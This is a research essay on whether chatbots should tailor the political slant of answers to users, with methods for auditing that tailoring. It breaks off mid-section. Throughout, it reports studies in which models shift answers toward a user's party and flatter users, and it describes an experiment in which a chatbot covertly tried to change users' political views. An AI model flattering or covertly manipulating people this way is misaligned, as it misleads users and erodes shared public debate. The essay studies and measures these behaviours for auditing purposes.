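The premises are hard to dispute. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists teaching that adapts to the learner among the main opportunities of personalised AI, and suggests that AI could help people dealing with a better-informed party. Some such tailoring looks harmless. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), which tests whether models give different demographic groups the same facts, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 simplified its answers for minors and compared border documents to a library card. On viewpoints that users request, the *Roadmap* argues that a model fixed to one set of values fails people who do not share them.

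These premises aren't enough to support the conclusion, though, because none of them is about the user's own political side. Differences in country or request change what the person is asking, so they would justify different answers even if the chatbot knew nothing about anyone's politics. Differences in knowledge or circumstances justify different explanations and examples, which need not favour either political side.

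A defender could accept this and restrict what the baseline depends on. Let k(u) be the facts about a user u that may affect the baseline, such as the country whose laws apply. If b(u) depends only on k(u), two users u and v with the same k have the same baseline, so relative neutrality requires s(u) = s(v). If k leaves out politics, users who differ only in their politics must get answers with the same slant. Most of the substantive disagreement is about which facts k should include.

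### The argument for one baseline

Opponents of separate baselines can also start from plausible premises:

1. People who vote on the same laws need a partly shared account of the issues.
2. Separate baselines allow a chatbot to agree with every user and still count as neutral.
3. Users cannot detect this, because they see only their own answers.
4. Therefore a chatbot should use one baseline for everybody.

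*ConsistencyAI* reports that, on border control, Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max opened its answers to one group of users (average age 39) with facts about enforcement and its answers to another (average age 21) with facts about geography. All the facts could be true, but two people from different groups would have trouble discussing the same policy. This is evidence that users receive different accounts, but it is harder to show that the difference harms them.

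Slanted answers may also change people's opinions less than critics fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot tried to influence users' views on universal basic income without telling them. The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the treatment group had discussed it. The researchers then added features that encouraged conversations about economics, but 40% still never discussed basic income. The result is less reassuring about personalised answers than about hidden campaigns, because personalised answers reach people when they ask about politics. Answers that match a reader's views would also tend to leave those views unchanged, so a study that measures changes of opinion could miss their effect.

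If the baseline for neutrality can depend on a user's politics, a chatbot that agrees with everyone is neutral by definition. Otherwise, the same behaviour counts as slant. GPT-5.5 came close to this behaviour on abortion in Timoneda's experiment, where it moved toward each user's stated position.

The premise about detection seems the strongest, because it holds however large the effects on opinion are. A newspaper prints one text for all its readers, so a critic who buys a copy can see what the others see. Timoneda points out that differences in how a chatbot treats its users exist only across conversations. A user who gets a balanced answer cannot know from it that somebody else got a partisan one. Timoneda also found that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness states how to treat a user whose politics the system has inferred, though the Model Spec's ranking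 of rules implies an answer.

*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary on personalised AI advisers, draws two political requirements from this concern: the norms these advisers apply should be open to public challenge, and some civic burdens should fall on everyone alike. Having to hear the other side's case is plausibly one of those burdens.

These points are strongest against baselines that depend on a user's inferred politics. They are weaker when the user can see what the answer depends on, such as a country the answer names. The argument therefore supports using the same baseline for users who differ only in their politics, but not necessarily for all users.

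### Five hard cases

Suppose that a Swede and an American both ask whether the government should play a larger part in health care. Sweden already funds most care from taxes, and its parties argue about waiting times and private providers. American parties argue about how many people the government should insure. A balanced answer about Sweden might score −1.5 on an American scale because the large Swedish parties all accept public funding. It therefore makes sense to use a separate baseline for each country's debate, whoever is asking. A Swede who asks about American health care should get an answer with the same slant as an American would get. The chatbot needs the user's location only to work out which country the question is about. Even this has a risk, since a government that suppresses a view could remove it from the range that the chatbot treats as normal.

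A café owner and a waiter who each ask how a $15 minimum wage would affect them are asking different questions and need different facts. If both ask whether the minimum wage should rise, they are asking about a policy that affects them both, and each needs to know what it would do to the other. Jobs are also a rough guide to politics, so a chatbot that selects facts by job could give partisan answers without using any political information. An auditor can check for this by looking at how often the adjustments for users' jobs favour the users' own side. Relevant facts sometimes count against that side. For example, the waiter has good reason to hear that employers may cut hours, and the owner that better-paid staff may stay longer. If the adjustments nearly always favour the users' own side, relevance is unlikely to explain them.

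The case for separate baselines is weakest when a Democrat and a Republican ask whether tariffs are good for the country. Party membership does not change what tariffs do to prices, and both users are part of the same national debate, so the answers they receive should have the same slant. A developer that wanted to please them would also have to guess their views from their party, and each party includes both supporters and opponents of tariffs.

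Someone who requests a conservative analysis of the minimum wage wants an answer at perhaps +2, and a balanced answer would not meet the request. The chatbot doesn't need a personal baseline to allow this, because the request is part of the question. All three properties compare answers to the same question, and Ana would get the same conservative analysis if she asked for it. Although the analysis is not neutral, the chatbot's handling of such requests can be, if it writes an equally good progressive analysis for anyone who asks.

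Deciding what to do is harder when a user's news comes almost entirely from one side. A chatbot might add extra opposing arguments to make the person's overall reading more balanced. This is personalisation by politics, but it moves the answer away from the user's side. A single answer can't fully balance such one-sided reading. If Ana has read nine articles with an average slant of −1, the answer would have to score +9 to bring the average of all ten texts to zero, but the scale ends at +3.

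Even brief exposure to the other side may do some good. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans talked about immigration for five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party, while a control group debated whether cats or dogs are better. The conversation about immigration reduced hostility toward the other party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied whether a chatbot shared the participant's party and their position on an issue they chose. Conversations that went against partisan expectations reduced polarisation.

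The participants who talked about immigration were told to learn how the other party thinks, so the result supports offering people opposing arguments but gives little support to adding them without telling the user. A chatbot that did so would have to guess Ana's reading habits, and she would not know that it had slanted her answer against her views. A balanced answer followed by an offer of the best opposing arguments would avoid both problems.

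### Why approval fails as a test of personalised answers

Maximum equal approval works when both sides rate the same answer. In the PARETO study, the balanced answer scored 0.69 with liberals and 0.68 with conservatives. Now suppose a chatbot gives liberals the liberal argument and conservatives the conservative one, and each side rates only the answer it receives. The scores are then 0.75 and 0.74, so the gap is still 0.01 and both sides approve more than before. If one applies the standard to the pair of answers, the flattering pair ranks above the balanced answer, which is no longer on the Pareto frontier.

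Asking users whether their answers are fair would not reveal that personalised answers take each user's side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, participants found answers that took their own side about as fair as balanced ones. Complaints would not reveal it either. Participants gave very low ratings to 14% of the one-sided answers and 4% of the balanced ones, but most of those unhappy with one-sided answers were probably on the other side, and personalisation would never show them those answers.

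Each answer therefore also needs a rating from the other side. Conservatives rated the liberal argument 0.47, and liberals rated the conservative argument 0.48. The gap is 0.28 for the answer Ana would receive and 0.26 for Ben's, compared with 0.01 for the balanced answer, so flattery clearly fails. The raters have to judge the answers that users get. Otherwise a developer could pass by submitting the default answer while flattering everyone who has memory switched on.

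If a waiter asked only about their own hours, raters from the other side should know that, or they may mark the answer down for ignoring employers. But raters who also know the waiter's politics may excuse flattery as helpfulness. Real conversations are private, so developers would probably have to use invented users, whose histories may reveal less than those of real users.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also defends equal approval with Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own place in society. When answers are personalised, this argument favours flattery over balance if approval scores are all that matter. Someone who did not know whether they would be liberal or conservative could expect a score of about 0.75 from flattery and less than 0.70 from balance. Preferring balance therefore requires another reason, such as the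 value of having a source that both sides trust.

### Tuning answers until nobody perceives bias

A developer might instead adjust each user's answers until that user no longer perceives any bias. Because partisans tend to perceive balanced texts as slanted against them (the hostile media effect), this method would pull answers toward the user's own side. Let v(u) be the user's politics on the slant scale and suppose, for simplicity, that the user perceives a slant of

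s(u) − h × v(u)

where h is a positive number for the strength of the effect. If v is −2 for Ana and h is 0.25, she perceives a balanced answer, with s = 0, as +0.5, which favours Ben's side. She perceives no slant only when s = h × v = −0.5. Ben, at v = +2, ends up with an answer at +0.5. Each of them now thinks the chatbot is unbiased, and their answers are a full point apart. This is relative neutrality with the user's perception as the baseline.

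Perceptions of bias also depend on what people have heard about a chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. When the researchers told participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, more people in both parties thought so, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. A developer that tuned answers to perceptions of bias could therefore change fair answers after a publicity campaign about bias.

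The pull towards giving people separate answers may be weak on many issues, because the balanced answers in PARETO did well with both sides. Developers can also sometimes reduce perceived bias while giving everyone the same answer. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, edits to liberal headlines made conservatives more receptive to them and caused no backlash among liberals. Those edits changed how a headline framed the issue. Replacing emotive words with milder ones had no effect.

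### Andrew Hall's case for choosing a viewpoint openly

Andrew Hall, a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution who helped measure perceived slant, thinks users should choose a chatbot's viewpoint themselves. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* uses the example of a question about restricting gender-affirming medical care for minors. A chatbot that knows a user cares about trans inclusion might give the best case against restrictions without saying it has tailored the answer. The user might never learn that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines. Hall would rather have the chatbot offer a choice, such as an analysis based on LGBTQ+ rights or one based on conservative social values.

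Hall's main reason is that models are bad at working out what people want from a political answer. Someone who asks may be ambivalent, angry or testing the system, and a model that guesses from tone and history will drift toward agreeing with them. Hall cites the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon withdrew because it made the model too agreeable. Hall also mentions research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. People who discover that a system has been guessing their politics may also stop trusting it, as Hall thinks happened with social media.

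The essay responds to OMB's guidance on federal AI purchases, which Hall reads as encouraging models to infer what users want. The exception for judgments that a user has prompted seems to fit Hall's proposal better than it fits inference, since a user who picks a viewpoint from a menu has plainly prompted it.

Hall built a small web app to try the idea. It gives a neutral answer first, with instructions based on the system prompts of Claude, OpenAI and Grok, and then offers answers from personas such as a libertarian or a MAGA supporter. The essay sketches three designs for a real chatbot and concedes that each has costs:

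| Design | What the user gets | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | An ordinary answer, then an offer of deeper analysis from a stated viewpoint | Users may seldom accept |
| Side by side | Answers from different viewpoints at once | There is more to read, and someone must choose the viewpoints |
| Marketplace | A menu of viewpoints before the conversation starts | It is cumbersome, and users may forget their choice or end up in an echo chamber |

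When users choose a political perspective from a menu, that perspective becomes part of the question rather than a fact about the user. Ana and Ben get the same neutral answer, and the same libertarian analysis if they ask for it, so neither needs a personal baseline. The neutral answer still needs a common baseline, which Hall's app takes from the companies.

One objection to letting users choose is that people will choose their own side. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…*, let almost 300 Americans choose between two chatbots for checking headlines, after showing them examples of the news outlets each one used. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Many people given a menu might therefore read much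 the same answers as under undisclosed personalisation, although they would know that the answers leaned their way.

People who chose a friendly chatbot still learned from it. When the chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by an average of 1.09 points on a five-point scale, and when it correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.85. In a companion experiment where everyone used both chatbots, correct verdicts mostly moved trust in the right direction, even when they came from the opposing side. But wrong verdicts also changed people's trust, and the chatbots had been told to cite fact-checking sites where possible, a check that is not available for answers about values.

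Open choice could have a larger drawback over time if developers train each viewpoint on feedback from the people who choose it. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of initially identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience (*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*). On 160 new questions on which the parties differ, the two models in a pair chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family.

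In a simulation, such differences attracted more one-sided audiences, whose feedback made the models differ even more. The 90% split is deliberately extreme, and Törnberg and colleagues do not claim the process is inevitable. In a small test with one model, drawing all the feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%. They also say that personalisation within a single model could reduce the pressure to switch between products, but would divide users in a less visible way.

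Someone also has to write the viewpoints that users choose from. Hall suggests partnerships with political groups, a marketplace for outside developers, or personas based on the published texts and speeches of well-known politicians. One reader replied that the app's five options left out Greens, social democrats and old-school Republicans, and that people should be able to describe themselves in their own words. Then nobody would have to decide which viewpoints to offer, but the model would again have to guess what someone who fits the description thinks.

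A less demanding option is to keep personalisation but make it visible. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) recommends that assistants tell users when an answer is personalised and which data went into it, let them set how far answers adapt to their views, and offer an unpersonalised alternative. Ana could then discover that her answer depends on her politics, though she might never open the alternative. Hall leaves open whether people learn more from quiet personalisation or from explicit choices, and how much less they would use a chatbot that made them choose. The companies that run chatbots, including Meta, from which Hall discloses consulting income, could find out by experiment.

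## How to measure slant and differences between users on one scale

Whichever design a company chooses, outsiders can check it only by comparing the answers that different users get. To do this, they need a scale for slant, a way to tell the effects of personalisation from chance variation, and a view on how large a difference must be to matter.

### Common lean and accommodation

An answer to Ana can favour the left because the chatbot leans left with everybody, or because it moves toward her own side. A simple equation separates the two:

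s(u) = a + c × p(u) + error

Here s(u) is the slant of one answer to user u, on the Princeton researchers' scale from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). The user's partisanship, p(u), runs from −1 for a strong Democrat through 0 for an independent to +1 for a strong Republican. The common lean, a, is the part of the slant that is the same for all users. Accommodation, c, is how far the slant moves toward the user's side for each unit of partisanship. The error is the random variation between answers.

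Suppose p is −1 for Ana and +1 for Ben. Apart from the error, Ana's answer scores a − c and Ben's scores a + c, so

a = (s(Ben) + s(Ana)) / 2

c = (s(Ben) − s(Ana)) / 2

Four invented chatbots show how the two parts combine.

| Chatbot | a | c | Ana's answer | Ben's answer | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left with everyone | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leans left and accommodates | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
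| Only accommodates | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The default answers in the table assume that the model treats an unknown user as an independent, so p is 0 and the default answer equals a whatever the value of c. A test that uses only default answers therefore cannot estimate accommodation. It would give a perfect score to the chatbot that only accommodates, even though its answers to Ana and Ben are 3 points apart. Invariance across users means that c is 0, and common-baseline neutrality, with the baseline at zero, means that both a and c are 0.

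Default answers may not measure the common lean reliably either, because a model may not treat an unknown user as an independent. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked models which answer an anonymous questioner wanted to hear, and the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. If a chatbot has a = 0 and c = 1 but treats unknown users as having p = −0.5, its default answer scores −0.5, and an auditor would mistake accommodation to an imagined user for a common lean.

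The straight line is also a simplification, because a chatbot's answers might shift a long way toward Republican users and hardly at all toward Democratic users. Auditors should therefore test both kinds of user and the default, and report the two shifts separately.

They should also estimate a and c for each topic. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall only because strongly partisan positions on different topics offset each other.

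### The noise floor

Because answers vary from run to run, auditors need to know the noise floor, the difference between repeated answers to the same user under the same settings. Suppose an auditor asks about the minimum wage twice from each account with memory off and twice with memory on, and gets these invented scores:

| Setting | Ana's two answers | Ben's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | −0.6 and −0.2 | −0.5 and −0.1 |
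| Memory on | −1.1 and −0.7 | +0.2 and +0.6 |

Each pair of repeated answers differs by 0.4, so the noise floor is 0.4. To compare the two users in the same way, the auditor pairs each of Ana's answers with each of Ben's and averages the sizes of the four differences. With memory off, the average is 0.25, which is below the noise floor, so there is no sign of personalisation. With memory on, it is 1.3, more than three times the noise floor.

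The same method can also be used to compare settings. Turning memory on changes Ana's answers by 0.5 on average and Ben's by 0.7. Ana's figure is barely above the noise floor, so the change in her answers could easily be due to chance.

With memory off, Ana's answers average −0.4 and Ben's −0.3, so a = −0.35 and c = 0.05. With memory on, the averages are −0.9 and +0.4, so a = −0.25 and c = 0.65. Nearly all of the change is in accommodation, c. An auditor who averaged the answers over both users would have seen a shift of only 0.1.

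If an auditor collects only one answer per user to each question, chance can look like personalisation. Absolute differences are never negative, so averaging them does not cancel out chance variation. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, two answers from the same distribution differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ, even when the user's identity has no effect on the answers. Chance variation does cancel out over many questions when the auditor averages signed differences, such as Ben's score minus Ana's.

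Two answers per setting illustrate the method but give a poor estimate of the noise floor, so a real audit needs many questions. Some researchers reduce the randomness instead. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero or the lowest value available. This makes small shifts easier to detect, but ordinary users get more random answers.

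### How far to trust judge models

An audit can involve thousands of answers, so most researchers use judge models to score them. The models' verdicts match people's fairly well on whether an answer is neutral and less well on which way it leans. For NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues compared their judge models' verdicts with experts' on about 160 answers for neutrality and 100 for direction. The F1 scores were 0.85 for neutrality and 0.73 for direction. F1 combines how often a judge's verdicts are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

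People often disagree about slant. In a test described in *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), human raters agreed only 64% of the time on whether political documents were left, centre or right. A judge model that agrees with individual readers about 64% of the time therefore does as well as another human reader.

Scoring a text as leaning the wrong way is the most damaging error, because an answer that accommodates the user's politics is then counted as opposing them. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found that GPT-4 often scored texts that favoured Joe Biden as favouring Donald Trump. They used Claude 3 instead, after checking that its scores for what participants had written correlated strongly (0.943) with the participants' own support for Trump. Both models are old, but the same check is still worth running on newer ones.

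A judge that is reliable for the common lean can still be unreliable for accommodation. Fu and colleagues used three judge models, and each pair ranked answers given without any user signal almost identically (rank correlations of at least 0.91). The judges agreed less about how answers shifted when the user gave both an identity and an opinion (correlations of 0.38 to 0.76). Studies of personalisation therefore need to check both the judge's scores for single answers and the differences it finds between users against human ratings.

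Judge models may also have political leanings, and they may favour answers from their own developer's models. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, addresses this favouritism. Its main judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it tested no Anthropic models, and a judge from another developer rescored every pair of answers. The two judges ranked the models consistently. Other studies separate judges from tested models less strictly. NewsBench used judges built on Claude and GPT models to grade newer Claude and GPT models, and two of the three judges in the study by Fu and colleagues were also among the 13 models tested.

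However, a judge model does not always favour its own writing. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four judge models rate 1,394 pairs of encyclopedia articles about politicians. Grok rated the articles in Grokipedia, which it wrote, as more biased than Wikipedia's, but by a smaller margin than any of the other judges did.

Using model judges from several developers does not remove a bias that they all share. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, asked nine models to place Middle Eastern and North African parties on political scales, and they agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86). But when one model rescored some of the same positions from cited documents, its scores moved by an average of 3.7 points on a 21-point scale, while the models had differed from one another by only about 2 points. Gara argues that no statistic computed from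 the models alone can reveal a shared error. An audit therefore needs some human ratings, preferably from people on both political sides.

### Judges whose baselines differ

Judges can agree on the order of answers and still disagree about which point on the scale is neutral. In the encyclopedia study, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude 25%, although ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale 88% of the time. The problem also occurs outside politics. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, on one set of student essays, the strictness of judge models varied by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

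Political scientists face a similar problem when survey respondents place parties on a left–right scale. One respondent's "4" may be another's "6". Aldrich-McKelvey scaling, published in 1977, assumes that each respondent shifts and stretches a common scale. For judge i and text j, it can be written as

Y(j) = shift(i) + stretch(i) × X(i, j) + error

where X(i, j) is the judge's score and Y(j) is the text's position on the common scale.

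Gary King and colleagues proposed a related method for surveys, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same fixed descriptions, and researchers use those ratings to correct each person's other ratings. In an audit, the vignettes would be fixed texts that every judge scores. For example, researchers might first agree on where three texts about the minimum wage fall on the scale. Two judges would then score those texts, followed by the answers to Ana and Ben.

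| Text | Agreed position | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for a rise | −2 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Both cases | 0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Case against a rise | +2 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Ana's answer | Unknown | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Ben's answer | Unknown | +0.5 | +0.9 |

Judge 1 scores everything half a point too far left, so adding 0.5 corrects its scores. Judge 2 scores the balanced text 0.4 too far right and uses only half the width of the scale, so its corrected score is 2 × (score − 0.4). Ana's corrected score is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 from Judge 1 and 2 × (−0.1 − 0.4) = −1 from Judge 2. Ben's is +1 from both.

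Before the correction, the judges also disagreed about accommodation, with Judge 1's scores giving c = 1 and Judge 2's giving c = 0.5. Subtracting one user's score from the other's removes a judge's shift but leaves the stretch. This matters for Fu and colleagues, who assume that any bias in their judges stays about the same across conditions, so that differences between conditions remain informative. The encyclopedia study suggests that a single shift may not be enough to describe how two judges differ, since Claude's ratings were higher than Mistral's by 0.35 points for Wikipedia and 0.47 for Grokipedia.

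Aldrich-McKelvey scaling estimates the texts' positions and the judges' distortions together, so the positions need not be agreed beforehand. The method requires at least three texts that all the judges have scored. With only two, shifting and stretching each judge's scores can make any judges agree perfectly, so the data cannot determine the texts' positions. Swatton (2023) proves this in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* and warns that a widely used software package returns numbers anyway.

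The method also does not settle which baseline to use, because the zero and units of its scale are only conventions. In a simulation by Swatton, averaging all the scores for each text recovered the positions as well as the method did. The correction is probably most useful when different judges have scored different answers, because the judges' shifts then do not affect every answer equally.

Fixed texts need checking too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judge models a left-leaning text, a right-leaning text and a balanced one. On a scale where positive scores mean left, the average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5 respectively. Either the balanced text leaned left or the judges did not score balance as zero, and the scores alone don't show which. A handful of texts is also too few to correct the scores reliably. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), rescaling judge models to match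 human ratings was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated examples.

No published study seems to apply Aldrich-McKelvey scaling or anchoring vignettes to chatbots' political answers. *PoliticsBench* came close, but used its fixed texts only to check the judges. Gara discussed both methods but relied on written definitions and regional examples to keep the scale consistent.

Researchers have applied a relative of these methods, the many-facet Rasch model, to judge models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for ratings of summaries. If P(k) is the probability that a judge gives rating k, then

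log(P(k + 1) / P(k)) = quality of the summary − severity of the judge − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for that step

A severe judge is less likely to give the higher of two neighbouring ratings. This version represents severity as a shift along the scale, with no separate stretching factor for each judge.

### Distance from each party's opinions

Auditors can compare a chatbot's answers to multiple-choice questions directly with opinion polls, without a judge. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times how far they move across the options.

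Suppose a poll asks whether the minimum wage should rise, and an auditor asks a chatbot the same question many times, posing as two users, Ana and Ben. The figures in this example are invented.

| Option | Democrats | Republicans | Answers to Ana | Answers to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Agree | 30% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Disagree | 10% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
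| Strongly disagree | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

For ordered options, the calculation uses running totals. After each of the first four options, the Democrats' totals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and Ana's are 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. The gaps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and their sum is 0.5. Dividing by 4, the largest possible sum, gives a distance of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

By the same method, Ana's answers are 0.45 from the Republicans'. Ben's are 0.30 from the Democrats' and 0.125 from the Republicans'. Subtracting the distance to Republicans from the distance to Democrats gives signed scores of −0.325 for Ana and +0.175 for Ben, where zero means equally far from both parties. The equations for a and c then give a common lean of −0.075 and an accommodation of 0.25.

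The Wasserstein distance can detect differences that average opinions hide. A group split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has the same average as a group that all chose "neither", but the distance between them is 0.5. The measure assumes that the options are equally far apart. It also penalises consistency, since a chatbot that always picks the same option has a nonzero distance from any group whose members disagree.

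Törnberg and Schimmel used this measure on 1,540 questions from Pew surveys. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, models' answers shifted by 0.081 when users described themselves as conservative Republicans but by only 0.010 when they described themselves as progressive Democrats, so the two shifts need separate estimates.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

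Suppose an auditor collects 20 answers for users like Ana and 20 for users like Ben, and their average slants differ by 0.3 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.32 to +0.92. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but small audits would find no significant difference for almost any chatbot. The interval also includes differences of almost a full standard deviation, so a company could not use this result to show that it treats the two groups equally.

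An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the groups differ by enough to matter. The auditor first states a tolerance, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the groups count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the tolerance.

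In the experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, two groups used the same unmodified chatbot, and their attitudes to universal basic income then differed by −0.009 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.024. The 90% interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.03, so the groups count as equivalent if the tolerance is 0.1 but not if it is 0.02, even though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.705).

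Small tolerances require large samples. For two independent groups of equal size, the number of answers needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.1, the more exact figures give 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 answers per group. An equivalence test needs slightly more, even if the true difference is exactly zero.

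| Difference or tolerance (standard deviations) | Answers per group to detect a difference | Answers per group to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 6,850 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,710 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 69 |

The formula assumes the answers are independent. Asking 157 questions ten times each produces 1,570 answers, but answers to the same question resemble one another, so they contain less information than answers to 1,570 different questions.

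Auditors can use that resemblance by putting every question to both users and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. If Ana's and Ben's scores have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, about 314 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, because subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation between questions.

### What tolerance is defensible

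A tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations is arbitrary. The tolerance could instead be based on how much slant it takes to change people's views. Experiments show that chatbots can change people's views, but most were not designed to measure how much slant that takes.

Potter and colleagues had 695 registered American voters discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with one of three models, and 240 others write down their thoughts instead. Nobody told the models to persuade, but their answers favoured Biden. These voters divided 100 points between the candidates before and after five exchanges with a model, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. Compared with the writing group, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. In the experiment by Aldahoul and Ibrahim, voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points toward that model's measured position.

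Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model told to argue for one of the top two candidates. The conversations affected candidate preference more than video advertisements typically do, according to the abstract of *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

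The basic-income experiment compared open persuasion with a setting closer to ordinary use. Participants' views moved by 0.36 standard deviations after one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against them, and by 0.034 after eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in such arguments when it could. The researchers estimate that these effects would shift a yes-or-no vote by 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively, although the smaller estimate was not distinguishable from zero.

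An auditor needs to compare a slanted answer with a balanced one on a subject the user has raised, and none of these comparisons quite does that. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued against a $15 minimum wage, while others watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page, so the study measures the effect of hearing an argument at all.

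In a side experiment in the basic-income study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a positive or a balanced view. Afterwards, those who got the positive view were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who got the balanced one, and a gap of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

This result can be used to estimate roughly how much a small slant would move views. Suppose that a judge would score the positive chatbot's answers 2 points away from the balanced ones on the scale from −3 to +3, and that the effect is proportional to slant. A slant of 0.2 points would then move views by about 0.017 standard deviations. Based on the vote estimates from the basic-income experiment, that would change the vote by between half a percentage point and one point among people who have such a conversation.

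Both assumptions could be wrong. Potter and colleagues found that the most pro-Biden model moved neutral voters the most but Trump supporters the least. Some Trump supporters hardened their views after noticing the slant.

How much common lean is tolerable also depends on how many people are exposed to it. According to an Anthropic analysis cited in the basic-income study, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and under 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A tolerance of about 0.2 points therefore seems defensible on ordinary policy questions. It would be too loose for answers about candidates shortly before a close election, when a small push in one direction could change the result.

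Accommodation needs a separate tolerance because it moves Ana and Ben in opposite directions. Its effects on a vote could largely cancel out even as the two move further apart. These experiments provide little evidence about that risk. In the basic-income study, the chatbot argued against what participants already believed. In the study by Potter and colleagues, Biden's supporters mostly heard agreement and did not change on average, but many had already given Biden all 100 points and could not have moved further toward him.

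To set a tolerance for accommodation, researchers would have to give some people answers that agree with them and others balanced answers, then measure what each group believes and what it knows about the other side's arguments. For now, auditors can publish confidence intervals for both a and c so that readers can apply a stricter tolerance if they want one.

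## Experiments that change only who seems to be asking

Researchers can estimate accommodation by asking a model the same political question many times and changing only what the prompt reveals about the user. Nearly every model in these experiments shifts its answers toward the user's side. The results conflict on whether the shift is larger for left-wing or right-wing users.

Researchers were using this method within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (June 2023), Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 that the user was a Democrat or a Republican and asked it about politicians. The answers were more positive about politicians from the user's own party. The most positive description of Donald Trump, written for a Republican, left out his two impeachments, while the most negative, written for a Democrat, mentioned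 them. A year later, *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, by Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, reported similar behaviour with biographies of German voters and politicians. Developers have since replaced those models many times.

### One sentence about the asker

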